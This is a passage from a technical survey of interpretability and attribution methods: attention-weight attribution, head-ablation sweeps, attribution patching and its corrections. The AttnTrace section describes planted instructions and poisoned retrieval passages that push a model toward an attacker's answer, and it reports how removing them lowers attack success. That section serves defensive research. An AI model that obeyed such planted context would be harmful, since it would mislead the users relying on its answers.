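| Gradient times input | 3 | 25,600 |
| Surrogate with 32 ablations | 32 | 2,000 |
| Leave-one-out over 50 sentences | 51 | 1,300 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 150 | 430 |
| Surrogate with 256 ablations | 256 | 250 |

These figures assume that all forward passes take equally long, but ContextCite's 32 shorter runs take only as much compute as 17 or 18 full passes. Compared with the 32-run version, AT2 would have to attribute nearly 3,800 answers before it saved compute overall, if its training examples were as long as the example. But shorter training examples would reduce the initial compute, and people who use the same model can share one set of coefficients.

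### AttnTrace searches long contexts for planted text

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) improves average attention without learning any coefficients. The method is meant to find passages, such as hidden instructions or false facts, that an attacker has planted in a long context, once the model has produced a suspicious output.

According to AttnTrace, one problem with plain averages of attention weights is that attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, while the weights on the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages over all heads but counts only the five tokens with the highest attention in each passage.

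The second problem is that a head's weights sum to one, so similar passages, such as several copies of an instruction, have to split the weight. Suppose a planted token contributes 20 to the sum in the softmax and all the ordinary tokens together contribute another 20, so the planted token gets a weight of 0.5. With five identical planted tokens, the sum is 120 and each gets only 0.17. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest weight among $m$ such tokens, which falls to $1/m$ when the head does not distinguish between them.

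To reduce this competition, AttnTrace repeatedly scores a random part of the context:

1. Choose 40% of the passages at random.
2. Run the model on these passages and the original response.
3. Score each chosen passage by its five most attended tokens.
4. Repeat this 30 times, and average each passage's scores, counting zero whenever the passage was absent.

With 50 passages, each run contains 20, so fewer copies of a planted instruction usually appear together. A passage appears in 12 runs on average, but the formula always divides by 30, so a passage that happens to appear 15 times scores two-thirds higher than an equally important one that appears nine times. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this source of error.

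AttnTrace uses more compute than AT2 because it needs new runs for each answer. In the standing example, its 30 short runs process as much text as about 14 full forward passes. This is roughly a quarter of the compute that leave-one-out uses and a tenth of what integrated gradients uses with 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of attack. For MuSiQue, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer five times into contexts that averaged about 11,000 words, and split them into passages of 100 words. For HotpotQA and Natural Questions, they retrieved 50 passages per question from a database in which an attacker had planted five false ones. Each method named five suspects, and precision is the share that contained planted text. The table also gives the time per answer in seconds:

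| Method | MuSiQue | Time | HotpotQA | Time | Natural Questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
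| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.96 | 8.5 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the attackers planted several copies of the same information, so removing one copy changed the output little. Its low scores correctly reflect that, but they don't help find the attack. Giving the model each passage alone avoids this problem. On MuSiQue, this method was nearly as precise as AttnTrace and took a fifth of the time, though it can miss passages that affect the output only in combination.

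AT2 beat average attention on all three sets of planted instructions but did worse on all three sets of false passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that competition between passages and poor transfer of the coefficients caused the worse results. The same competition affects average attention, so poor transfer more likely explains why AT2 did worse than average attention. The coefficients seem to transfer less reliably than Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own tests suggested.

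A method can find planted text without finding what caused the answer, since the model may have ignored some of the copies. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing AttnTrace's top five passages. With three planted instructions in each MuSiQue context, Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer to 77% of questions before the removal and 1% after. So the five passages together included the cause, although the test does not show how much each contributed.

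They also used Llama-3.1-8B to trace the outputs of closed models, whose attention weights are not public. For GPT-5, removing the suspected texts reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%. This works when the planted text is closely related to the output, but Llama's attention cannot show how GPT-5 processed the context.

### Reading sources from one head in a circuit

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) use a single attention head for attribution in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. They study questions whose answers the model can copy from the context, and look for the circuit (the set of components and connections) that does the copying.

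They wrote contexts for 1,000 factual questions and replaced each correct answer with a similar but wrong one. One context places the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so a model that answers "New York" must have used the context. For each question, they also prepared a corrupted version with an unrelated context, such as one stating that Big Sur is in California.

The search uses activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Basu and colleagues copy a head's activation from the corrupted run into the original run, hold the other components at their original values, and measure how much the answer's probability falls. Patching about ten heads together reduced the answer's average probability to below 5%.

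From these heads, they choose the one whose attention over the context has the lowest entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. The chosen head concentrates on the words of the answer. For each answer token, their method, AttnAttrib, finds the sentence this head attends to most. It then ranks these sentences by their highest attention weight. It needs no extra forward passes once the head is known.

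AttnAttrib matched the annotated source sentences better than gradients, sentence similarity and two ways of asking the model to name its source. On single-step HotpotQA questions, its F1 score was about 20% higher than the baselines'. For longer answers, Basu and colleagues found that removing AttnAttrib's top-ranked sentences changed the response's log-probability more than removing the baselines' top-ranked sentences. They also found a suitable head in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. They did not compare AttnAttrib with AT2 or ContextCite, so it is unclear whether one well-chosen head works as well as a weighted sum of all heads.

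They also found that when the model ignored the context and answered from memory, the chosen head still attended strongly to the place in the context where the answer should have been. AttnAttrib would wrongly identify the sentence there as the source, and every other method in this section could make the same mistake. Running the model once without the context, as in the previous section, would help detect such cases.

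### What attention methods need

Integrated gradients needs only a model, an example and a baseline. AT2 also needs training examples and thousands of ablations, and AttnAttrib needs questions with altered answers to find its head. Fine-tuning the model can change what a head does, so AT2's coefficients or AttnAttrib's choice of head may then be out of date. AttnTrace needs no training, but it requires choosing the number of tokens, the share of passages and the number of runs.

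All three methods need access to the model's internals, as does integrated gradients, whereas removing sources requires only the probabilities of the response tokens. The attention methods avoid the backward pass and its memory use, but they need attention weights, which the recurrent layers in models such as Qwen3.5-9B don't have. Gradients still pass through those layers.

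## Why is ablating every attention head expensive?

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the head affects the answer. We can measure its effect by ablating it, which means changing its output and running the model again. Each run tests one head, so the 1,024 heads in the standing example require 1,024 forward passes per answer. That is about 20 times as much compute as leave-one-out over the sentences, and about seven times as much as integrated gradients with 50 steps.

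### What to put in place of a head

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe all of these tests with one formula. Let $F$ be the output we want to explain, such as the log-probability of the response, and let $o$ be the head's normal output. Ablation forces $o$ to take a new value $\tilde{o}$ and measures the difference:

$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o).$$

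Zero ablation sets $\tilde{o}$ to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over many other prompts. Activation patching sets it to the output the same head produced at the same position on a second prompt.

The choice of ablation can change which heads seem to matter. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of "21". One copies the distance from the recap, while the other raises the logits of two-digit numbers on every prompt. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each ablation changes the logit, ignoring later layers.

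| Replacement | Head that copies the distance | Head that always favours numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −3 |
| Average over other prompts | −2.8 | 0 |
| Value from a recap with other distances | −3 | 0 |

Zeroing makes the two heads look equally important, although only one uses the recap. It can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation reduces this risk but does not remove it, especially on unusual inputs.

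The result of patching depends on the second prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and the country as Spain with one that gives Beijing and China. Patching can reveal a head that passes on the name of the city, because its output differs between the two prompts, but patching a head that only registers that a country should come next changes nothing, because its output is the same on both. Similarly, a second recap with different distances would reveal the heads that carry the distances, but not those that recognise a field goal. Replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one could reveal both. The replacement should have the same number of tokens so that later positions still line up.

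Patching can also run in either direction. Kramár and colleagues copy activations from the altered prompt into the original run. Causal tracing, which Zhang and colleagues describe, does the reverse. It adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

The two directions, altering a head in the original run and restoring one in the altered run, can give opposite results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, altering one has no effect, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, altering one removes it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

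A more targeted option is to change a head's attention weights. This changes which tokens the head reads from, but not what it would write for each one. For example, we could block a head from reading the field-goal sentences to test whether its effect on the output comes from reading them. The weights must still sum to one, so the head will read more from the rest of the recap, which may itself change the output.

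### The cost of one sweep

A full sweep with zero ablation on the answer about Rackers would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the recap, the question and the original response, and record the response's log-probability.
2. Set the output of the first head in layer 1 to zero at every position, run the model on the same text again, and record how much the log-probability falls.
3. Restore that head and repeat step 2 for the next one, until all 32 heads in all 32 layers have had a turn.

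Patching needs one more run to collect the replacement values. Mean ablation needs a larger set of runs to compute the averages, but only once per model.

A sweep on one prompt can explain one answer. To find the heads that a model generally uses to read its context, we have to average over many prompts, because a head may matter on one and not on another. Testing heads in groups takes far more runs:

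| What the sweep tests | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Every head on one prompt | 1,024 |
| Every head on 100 prompts | 102,400 |
| Every pair of heads on one prompt | 523,776 |
| Every head at each of 1,100 token positions | 1,126,400 |
| Every group of three heads on one prompt | 178,433,024 |

If a forward pass took a tenth of a second, the first sweep would take less than two minutes and the second almost three hours. Ablating the pairs would take over 14 hours, and ablating the groups of three would take almost seven months.

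Some of this work is avoidable. Zeroing a head in layer 20 changes nothing in the first 19 layers, so the model can reuse their stored results. Averaged over all layers, this saves about half the compute. Ablating heads only at the response's positions saves more, because the model can then reuse everything it computed for the recap. Each run processes 100 tokens instead of 1,100, and the whole sweep takes about as much compute as 93 full passes. But this shorter sweep doesn't measure what heads do within the recap, such as linking "two more" to "field goals".

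### A head-by-head study of translation

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, ran a sweep on a task that requires context. The English word "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun is often in an earlier sentence. For each of 12,000 examples, the model scored several German translations that differed only in the pronoun, and was counted as correct if it gave the right one the highest probability.

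They tested two translation models, which they had fine-tuned to take previous sentences as input. OpusMT has six layers of eight heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the English text, within the German text, and from German to English, for a total of 144 heads. The version of NLLB-200 they used has 576.

Instead of zeroing a head, they set how much it attended to a chosen word. If the head normally gives that word a weight of $a$, they change the weight to $C$ and rescale the weight $a_j$ of every other token:

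$$a_j' = \frac{1 - C}{1 - a}\, a_j.$$

Suppose a head gives an attention weight of 0.2 to the noun that "it" refers to, and weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two other tokens. The other two weights become 0.00625 and 0.00375 with $C = 0.99$, and about 0.62 and 0.37 with $C = 0.01$.

Mąka and colleagues tried this for five relations between words, such as from the German pronoun to the German noun or to the English pronoun. Each relation belongs to one kind of attention, so there are 240 combinations of head and relation in OpusMT and 960 in NLLB-200. With three candidate translations per example, testing the 240 combinations at a single value of $C$ requires scoring about 8.6 million translations.

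Most heads paid little attention to any of these words. The most influential head, in OpusMT's last decoder layer, attended from the German pronoun to the noun. Lowering its attention to 0.01 reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so the other 143 heads could not fully replace it. The table shows OpusMT's accuracy when one head's attention is raised to 0.99, with one column for the model that takes one previous sentence as context and another for the model that takes three.

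| Head | Word it attends to | One sentence | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 78.4% | 79.1% |
| Decoder layer 6, head 4 | German noun | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Decoder layer 6, head 6 | German noun | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Decoder layer 6, head 7 | German noun | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| German-to-English layer 5, head 1 | English pronoun | 80.8% | 81.6% |

Lowering a head's attention tests whether the model relies on that head for this relation, which is the question in component localisation, while raising it tests whether the head could help if it attended more. One encoder head in OpusMT barely attended to the noun, but forcing it to do so improved accuracy by up to 2 points. This improvement doesn't show that the unmodified model used the head to choose pronouns.

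Six heads in OpusMT stood out for their attention from the German pronoun to the English one, but changing that attention affected accuracy for only two. This is direct evidence that a head can attend to a relevant word without affecting the result. Mąka and colleagues also ignored any loss of accuracy at 0.99, because the head may have lost access to other tokens it needed.

The sweep on French translations was less informative. NLLB-200 already chose the right French pronoun 91.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and changing its heads had smaller effects than in German.

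Larger language models have more heads, and each test takes longer. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) calculated how long it would take to test every head in EuroLLM 9B, which has 1,344. Testing ten relations per head on the German test set would take 13,440 evaluations of 26 minutes each on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. That is 5,824 hours, or about eight months on one card. The researchers therefore used gradients to choose which heads to test.

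### What single-head tests miss

A sweep can give a low score to a head that contributes to the output, because another head can make the same contribution. In EuroLLM 1.7B, Maka and colleagues examined a head in layer 14 that attended strongly to the English pronoun. Lowering that attention to 0.01 did not significantly reduce accuracy. They suggest that other heads compensate, including one in layer 15 that attends to nearly the same place. But they did not report removing both heads together, so this remains a hypothesis. Alternatively, the model may not need this information from either head.

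Raising the attention of two heads at once gives some evidence about how much their effects overlap. Mąka and colleagues tested five to eight of the most helpful heads in each setting in pairs. They defined overlap as the share of the separate gains that disappears when the two changes are combined. For example, if two heads add 5 and 3 points separately but 6.8 points together, the overlap is $1.2/8 = 15\%$. Overlap was mostly below 20% for German and between 15% and 26% for French, so these heads largely complement each other. Because the heads were chosen for helping on their own, the test would miss two heads that help only in combination, or two that can each replace the other.

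Unlike a redundant head, which already does the same work in the normal run, a compensating component changes its output only after the removal. Kadem and Zheng warn that such backup heads can make a model look more redundant than it is in normal operation. Suppose zeroing a head directly lowers the logit of "21" by 3, and later heads compensate by raising it by 2.4. The effect measured in the sweep is then only 0.6.

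Normalisation can cause compensation even if no other head changes its output. In the simplified example from earlier, the model divides the vector (3, 4) by its length and gets (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the 3, the result is (0, 1). The second number grows from 0.8 to 1. If that number also supports the answer, its growth makes up for part of the loss.

Kramár and colleagues measured how strongly the rest of a model can counteract a change. They patched individual neurons in the open model Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, and divided each neuron's direct effect, which bypasses later layers, by its total effect. The ratio was 12.2 for one neuron and 5.35 for another. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later layers cancelled about 92% of the first neuron's direct effect and 81% of the second's.

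These were extreme cases, which Kramár and colleagues highlighted because cancellation had caused a gradient estimate to miss them. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was only 0.77. The experiment shows that a component can have a large direct effect and still get a low score in a sweep, but not how often later heads compensate for a missing head.

Testing pairs would catch two heads that can replace each other, but would miss groups of three. Removing a larger group in one run is more practical when there is already a reason to suspect those heads. The circuit search for AttnAttrib did this with about ten heads. But a large effect from removing a group does not show how much each head contributed.

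### Why sweeps remain the reference

Zhang and colleagues call such interventions the gold standard for localisation. A sweep actually ablates each head and measures the result, including any response from later layers.

Ablating every head is also the only way to find out which important heads a faster method has missed. Checking whether a highly ranked head is actually irrelevant takes one forward pass, but finding an important head that was ranked near the bottom requires testing the low-ranked heads too. Kramár and colleagues therefore compare methods by how many forward passes it takes to compute the scores and then find the most important components by testing them in ranked order. To know which components those were, they first had to measure the effects directly, which took so much compute that many of their tests used only a single pair of prompts.

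A sweep shows whether the output depends on a head, but not what the head does. Removing a head that the model needs for ordinary grammar may make "21 yards" less likely even if the head carries no information from the recap. One can check this by ablating the same head on a question that the model answers from memory. If the answer's log-probability falls just as much, the head is probably not specific to the context. As Kadem and Zheng point out, one head may also do several unrelated jobs, and a head that is necessary for an answer may be far from sufficient.

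The results also depend on how we measure the output. In the earlier example, "21", "25" and "27" had logits of 5, 3 and 1. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logits of "21" and "25" by 2 each. The probability of "21" falls from 0.87 to 0.79, but the difference between the two logits is still 2. A sweep based on probability would therefore give this head a nonzero score, while one based on the logit difference would give it zero. A score that takes less compute can then agree well with one sweep and poorly with the other, even on the same model and prompt.

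## Can gradients predict the effect of ablating each head?

A sweep runs the model once for every head. Attribution patching estimates the results of all those runs from a single backward pass. As before, $o$ is what a head writes on the original prompt, and $\tilde{o}$ is its replacement from a second prompt, such as a recap with other distances. If the output $F$ depended on the head in a straight line, the effect of patching would equal the change in the head's vector times the gradient:

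$$\Delta F \approx (\tilde{o} - o) \cdot \nabla_o F.$$

For example, if the head writes (2, −1) on the original recap and (0.5, 1) on the altered one, its vector changes by (−1.5, 2). With a gradient of (0.4, 0.1), the estimate is −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and store what every head writes.
2. Run it on the original prompt and response, and store the same vectors.
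3. Run one backward pass from the log-probability of the response, which gives the gradient for every head at every position.
4. For each head, multiply the changes by the gradients and add up the products.

Two forward passes and one backward pass take about as much compute as four forward passes, compared with more than 1,000 for the sweep. The same three passes give a separate score for each head at each of the 1,100 token positions. Measuring those effects by ablation would take over a million runs. The saving is even larger for smaller components such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

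To estimate zero ablation, we set $\tilde{o}$ to zero and skip the second prompt. The formula is then gradient times input with the sign flipped, applied to heads instead of tokens.

The choice of output $F$ matters more for the gradient method than for an ablation sweep. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the method fails if $F$ is the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. That divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero and every head gets a score of zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in ARC-JSD would cause the same problem.

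Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank components and then actually patch only the top ones. In the running example, testing the top 50 heads would take about 54 forward passes in total. Low-ranked heads are never tested, so underestimating a head's effect is a more serious error than overestimating it.

### When the gradient misses a head

Suppose the output is the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-a})$ and patching changes $a$ from 6 to 0. The output falls by 0.498, from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.015. If we patch in the other direction, from 0 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the predicted rise is 1.5, three times the actual rise.

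Integrated gradients can correct this by averaging the slope along the path from one activation to the other. With five steps, the slopes at the midpoints (5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6) average 0.083. Multiplying this average by 6 gives the correct answer, 0.498.

Integrating gradients for every attention head uses more compute than the ablation sweep it would replace. Each head needs its own path, with the other heads free to respond as they would in a real patch. With five steps per head, 1,024 heads take 5,120 forward and backward passes, which use about as much compute as 15,000 forward passes. The integral equals the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path, and patching the head measures that difference exactly in one run.

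Moving all the heads along their paths together takes only five forward and backward passes, but it doesn't measure the effect of patching each head separately. For example, if two heads can replace each other, the joint path can split the credit between them, although patching either one alone changes nothing.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and proposed a correction for each. They call the corrected method AtP*.

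One reason is saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. If only one key changes, the weight on that token follows a sigmoid, like the output in the example above. Suppose a head's weight on "21" is 0.998, changing the key lowers it to 0.5, and the output rises by 4 for each unit of weight. The output then falls by about 2, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.06.

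AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key to get their exact change, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. When Kramár and colleagues ranked attention components in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from this correction. But it applies only to patched queries and keys. If we patch a head's output instead, the saturated attention may be in a later head, and AtP* still uses a linear approximation for that head.

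The other reason is cancellation. In an earlier example, zeroing a head directly lowered the logit of "21" by 3 and later heads raised it by 2.4, for a net drop of 0.6. If the gradient overestimates the later heads' increase by a quarter, it predicts an increase of 3, and the ablated head gets a score of zero.

To disrupt such cancellations, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose our head is in layer 10 and all the compensation passes through layer 20. Blocking layer 20 gives an estimate of 3, blocking layer 10 removes the head's effect, and blocking any other layer still gives zero. The formula divides the sum by 31 instead of 32 because the pass that blocks the head's own layer can't contribute, so the score is 3/31, or about 0.1. That is far below 0.6, but the head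 now ranks above those that do nothing.

This correction, GradDrop, adds 32 backward passes in the running example, bringing AtP*'s total compute to the equivalent of about 70 forward passes, or about a fifteenth of the sweep. That fraction is much smaller when scoring millions of neurons, because the number of backward passes depends only on the number of layers.

In tests on several models, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located the important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried, and that AtP* improved on it further. GradDrop looked worse on their overall measure of compute because it needs extra backward passes, although it found some components that the other methods missed. One of the three neurons for which it helped most had no direct effect on the output, so if cancellation was the problem there, it must have been between different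 indirect routes.

They also propose patching random groups of low-ranked components to check for any that even AtP* misses. If this rarely changes the output, a large missed effect is unlikely, unless the effects within each group tend to cancel.

### Weak agreement in 2023

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. They compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

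Syed and colleagues conclude from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but noisy estimates of roughly the right size would give a similar slope. When two sets of scores vary by the same amount, the slope equals their correlation, and an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52. There is better evidence of overestimation for the few edges with the most extreme scores. When Syed and colleagues changed those activations gradually, the output levelled off, so the gradient at the start overestimated the total change.

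The ranking was useful even though the estimates were rough. Researchers had already identified by hand the edges that three tasks depended on. On two of the three, attribution patching recovered these edges better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time. On the documentation task, using gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked best. But Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-identified sets of edges are imperfect too, and agreement on edges in a four-layer model is weak evidence about heads in a large one.

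### Correcting for curvature

The gradient goes wrong when the output bends as the head's vector changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate this bend and add it to the score. If $\delta = \tilde{o} - o$ is the change in the head's vector, then

$$\Delta F = \nabla_o F \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output, which describe how the gradient changes as the head's vector changes. $H$ is too large to compute in full, but the correction uses only the product $H\delta$. A second backward pass through the first one computes this product directly.

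The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size, so the correction works best for small patches. Zhang and Wang divide larger patches into several steps and correct each step separately. The table shows the results of each method on the sigmoid, for a moderate patch and for the large one above.

| Method | Drop from $a=2$ to $a=0$ | Drop from $a=6$ to $a=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | 0.381 | 0.498 |
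| Attribution patching | 0.210 | 0.015 |
| One corrected step | 0.370 | 0.059 |
| Five corrected steps | 0.382 | 0.488 |
| IG with five midpoint steps | 0.381 | 0.498 |

One corrected step removes most of the error for the moderate patch. At $a = 6$, however, the curve is so flat that even its curvature is little indication of the steep part ahead.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to predict when attribution patching will be inaccurate. The ratio is 0.76 for the moderate patch and 3.0 for the large one. They also tried to predict the error for a neuron from the curvature of its activation function, but that curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04). Most of the network's curvature comes from the layers after the patched component.

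On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, they flagged every estimate with a ratio above 0.3. This caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. Computing the ratio already involves computing the correction, so every estimate can be corrected without more compute. Their suggestion to correct only the flagged components therefore saves compute only if those components then get the version with several steps.

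#### How much compute does the correction take?

Zhang and Wang count one backward pass per head for attribution patching, two for one corrected step, and ten for either five corrected steps or IG with ten steps. By this count, the correction would not save compute over a sweep that patches every head. Even if all heads share the first backward pass, the second passes for 1,024 heads take about as much compute as 2,048 forward passes, twice as much as the sweep.

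Elsewhere the paper describes a single second pass that covers all heads at once, and its timings are consistent with this. On Pythia-410M, scoring all components took 0.8 seconds per prompt without the correction and 2.2 with it. In the running example, this version would take about six forward passes.

A shared pass does not compute quite the same correction, though. For head $i$, it gives

$$\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\, \delta_j,$$

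which includes interactions with every other head, while the effect of patching head $i$ alone depends only on the term with $j = i$. Liaw and colleagues had the same problem with sources, and used random multipliers so that the unwanted terms would average to zero. Doing that for heads would take several more passes.

#### Results on three models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on three tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. The second prompt swaps the names. In another, the model completes the year a war ended, which must be later than the year it began. In the third, the model supplies simple facts. For the last two tasks, the second prompt replaces one token with a random one.

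The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects across all heads. The IG column uses a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
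| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

One corrected step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on names, because the patch was too large for a second-order estimate. Five steps reduced the error below that of attribution patching. Across nine combinations of model and task, five corrected steps were slightly better than ten IG steps on two and statistically tied with them on seven.

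IG along a single head's path should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, but for Pythia-410M on names, the error rose from 17.26% with ten steps to 18.47% with 35. Something other than too few steps must be causing the error, perhaps a mismatch between the patches that Zhang and Wang measured and the paths they integrated along. The same problem may explain why the error on the factual questions was at least 30% for every method and model.

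Their largest relative improvement is also doubtful. They report that one corrected step lowered the error for Gemma-2-2B on the years task from 7.41% to 0.62%. But they also say this task is incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers, and they give no results for the other methods.

Attribution patching was much more accurate for typical heads. Its median relative error over all heads was 4.1% on Pythia-410M, 5.1% on GPT-2 and 7.4% on Gemma-2-2B, and one corrected step lowered these to 1.1%, 1.3% and 0.8%. The table uses a different measure, but the contrast suggests that gradients are least reliable for the heads that matter most.

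The correction matters less if the scores are only used to choose which heads to patch. For GPT-2 on names, attribution patching identified 95% of the 20 most important heads, and the correction identified all of them. One head in layer 4 was seventh by measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while the correction ranked it 12th. Patching the top 30 heads would have found it with or without the correction, using a few more forward passes.

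Zhang and Wang also compared their second-order correction with AtP* on the heads of Pythia-410M. The error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for their own implementation of AtP*, and 1.0% for their correction. They list AtP* as needing no more compute than attribution patching, but GradDrop alone would add 24 backward passes for this 24-layer model.

### Choosing heads to test in translation models

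Maka and colleagues used gradients to avoid the eight-month sweep of EuroLLM 9B. As in the earlier pronoun study, each test raises a head's attention from one word to another, such as from a German pronoun to its noun. The gradients have to predict which combinations of head and word relation will improve translation accuracy:

1. Run the model on the correct translation and on versions with a wrong word in place of the ambiguous one.
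2. Combine the probabilities into a loss, which is low when the model prefers the correct version.
3. Run a backward pass from the loss to every attention weight.
4. For each combination, find how much a small increase in attention would lower the loss, and average this over all examples.
5. Run the real test only for the combinations with the highest scores.

Unlike attribution patching, this score leaves out the size of the change. Suppose one head gives the noun a weight of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Raising both weights to 0.99 changes the first by 0.89 and the second by 0.09, yet the two heads get the same score if their gradients are equal.

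#### Seven losses

Maka and colleagues compared seven losses. The one they recommend looks at the probability of the correct word, $p_{\text{right}}$, and that of the most likely wrong word, $p_{\text{wrong}}$:

$$L = \max(0,\ \mu + p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}}).$$

They set the margin $\mu$ to zero, so only examples that the model gets wrong affect the score. If the correct pronoun has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, both the loss and its gradient are zero.

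Another loss uses the same difference in probability without cutting it off at zero. Two more replace the probabilities in these losses with their logarithms, and another two use log-probabilities of the whole sentence instead of the ambiguous word. The last is the negative log-probability of the correct word and doesn't include the wrong ones.

To compare the losses, Maka and colleagues first ran real tests on every combination in seven settings, except that for EuroLLM 9B they tested only some of the word relations. They then measured how close to the top each loss ranked the combinations that clearly improved accuracy. Their measure, average precision, is 1 if all of these come first. With two such combinations ranked first and fourth, it would be the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75.

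The recommended loss scored between 0.451 and 0.680 and was the best in five of the seven settings. The negative log-probability scored below 0.04 in six of the seven, likely because a head can make both the correct pronoun and the wrong ones more probable, which does not help the model choose between them.

#### How well the scores match the measured effects

The next table gives the correlations between the recommended loss's gradients and the measured changes in accuracy. Pearson correlation compares the values and Spearman correlation compares the rankings. Most settings test pronouns, but the one marked "verbs" tests cases where English leaves out a verb that German needs.

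| Model and setting | Pearson, all | Spearman, all | Pearson, gains only | Spearman, gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German, five context sentences | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German, one context sentence | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.622 | 0.546 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German | 0.423 | 0.314 | 0.705 | 0.362 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.747 | 0.494 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French | 0.046 | 0.283 | 0.831 | 0.359 |
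| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs | 0.082 | 0.243 | 0.880 | 0.598 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German | 0.415 | 0.289 | 0.671 | 0.470 |

Maka and colleagues' description of the correlations as moderate to strong is true only of the last two columns, which leave out every combination that did not improve accuracy. Over all combinations, the Spearman correlation never exceeds 0.333, and for Qwen on French pronouns the Pearson correlation is close to zero. Knowing which combinations to leave out requires running the sweep.

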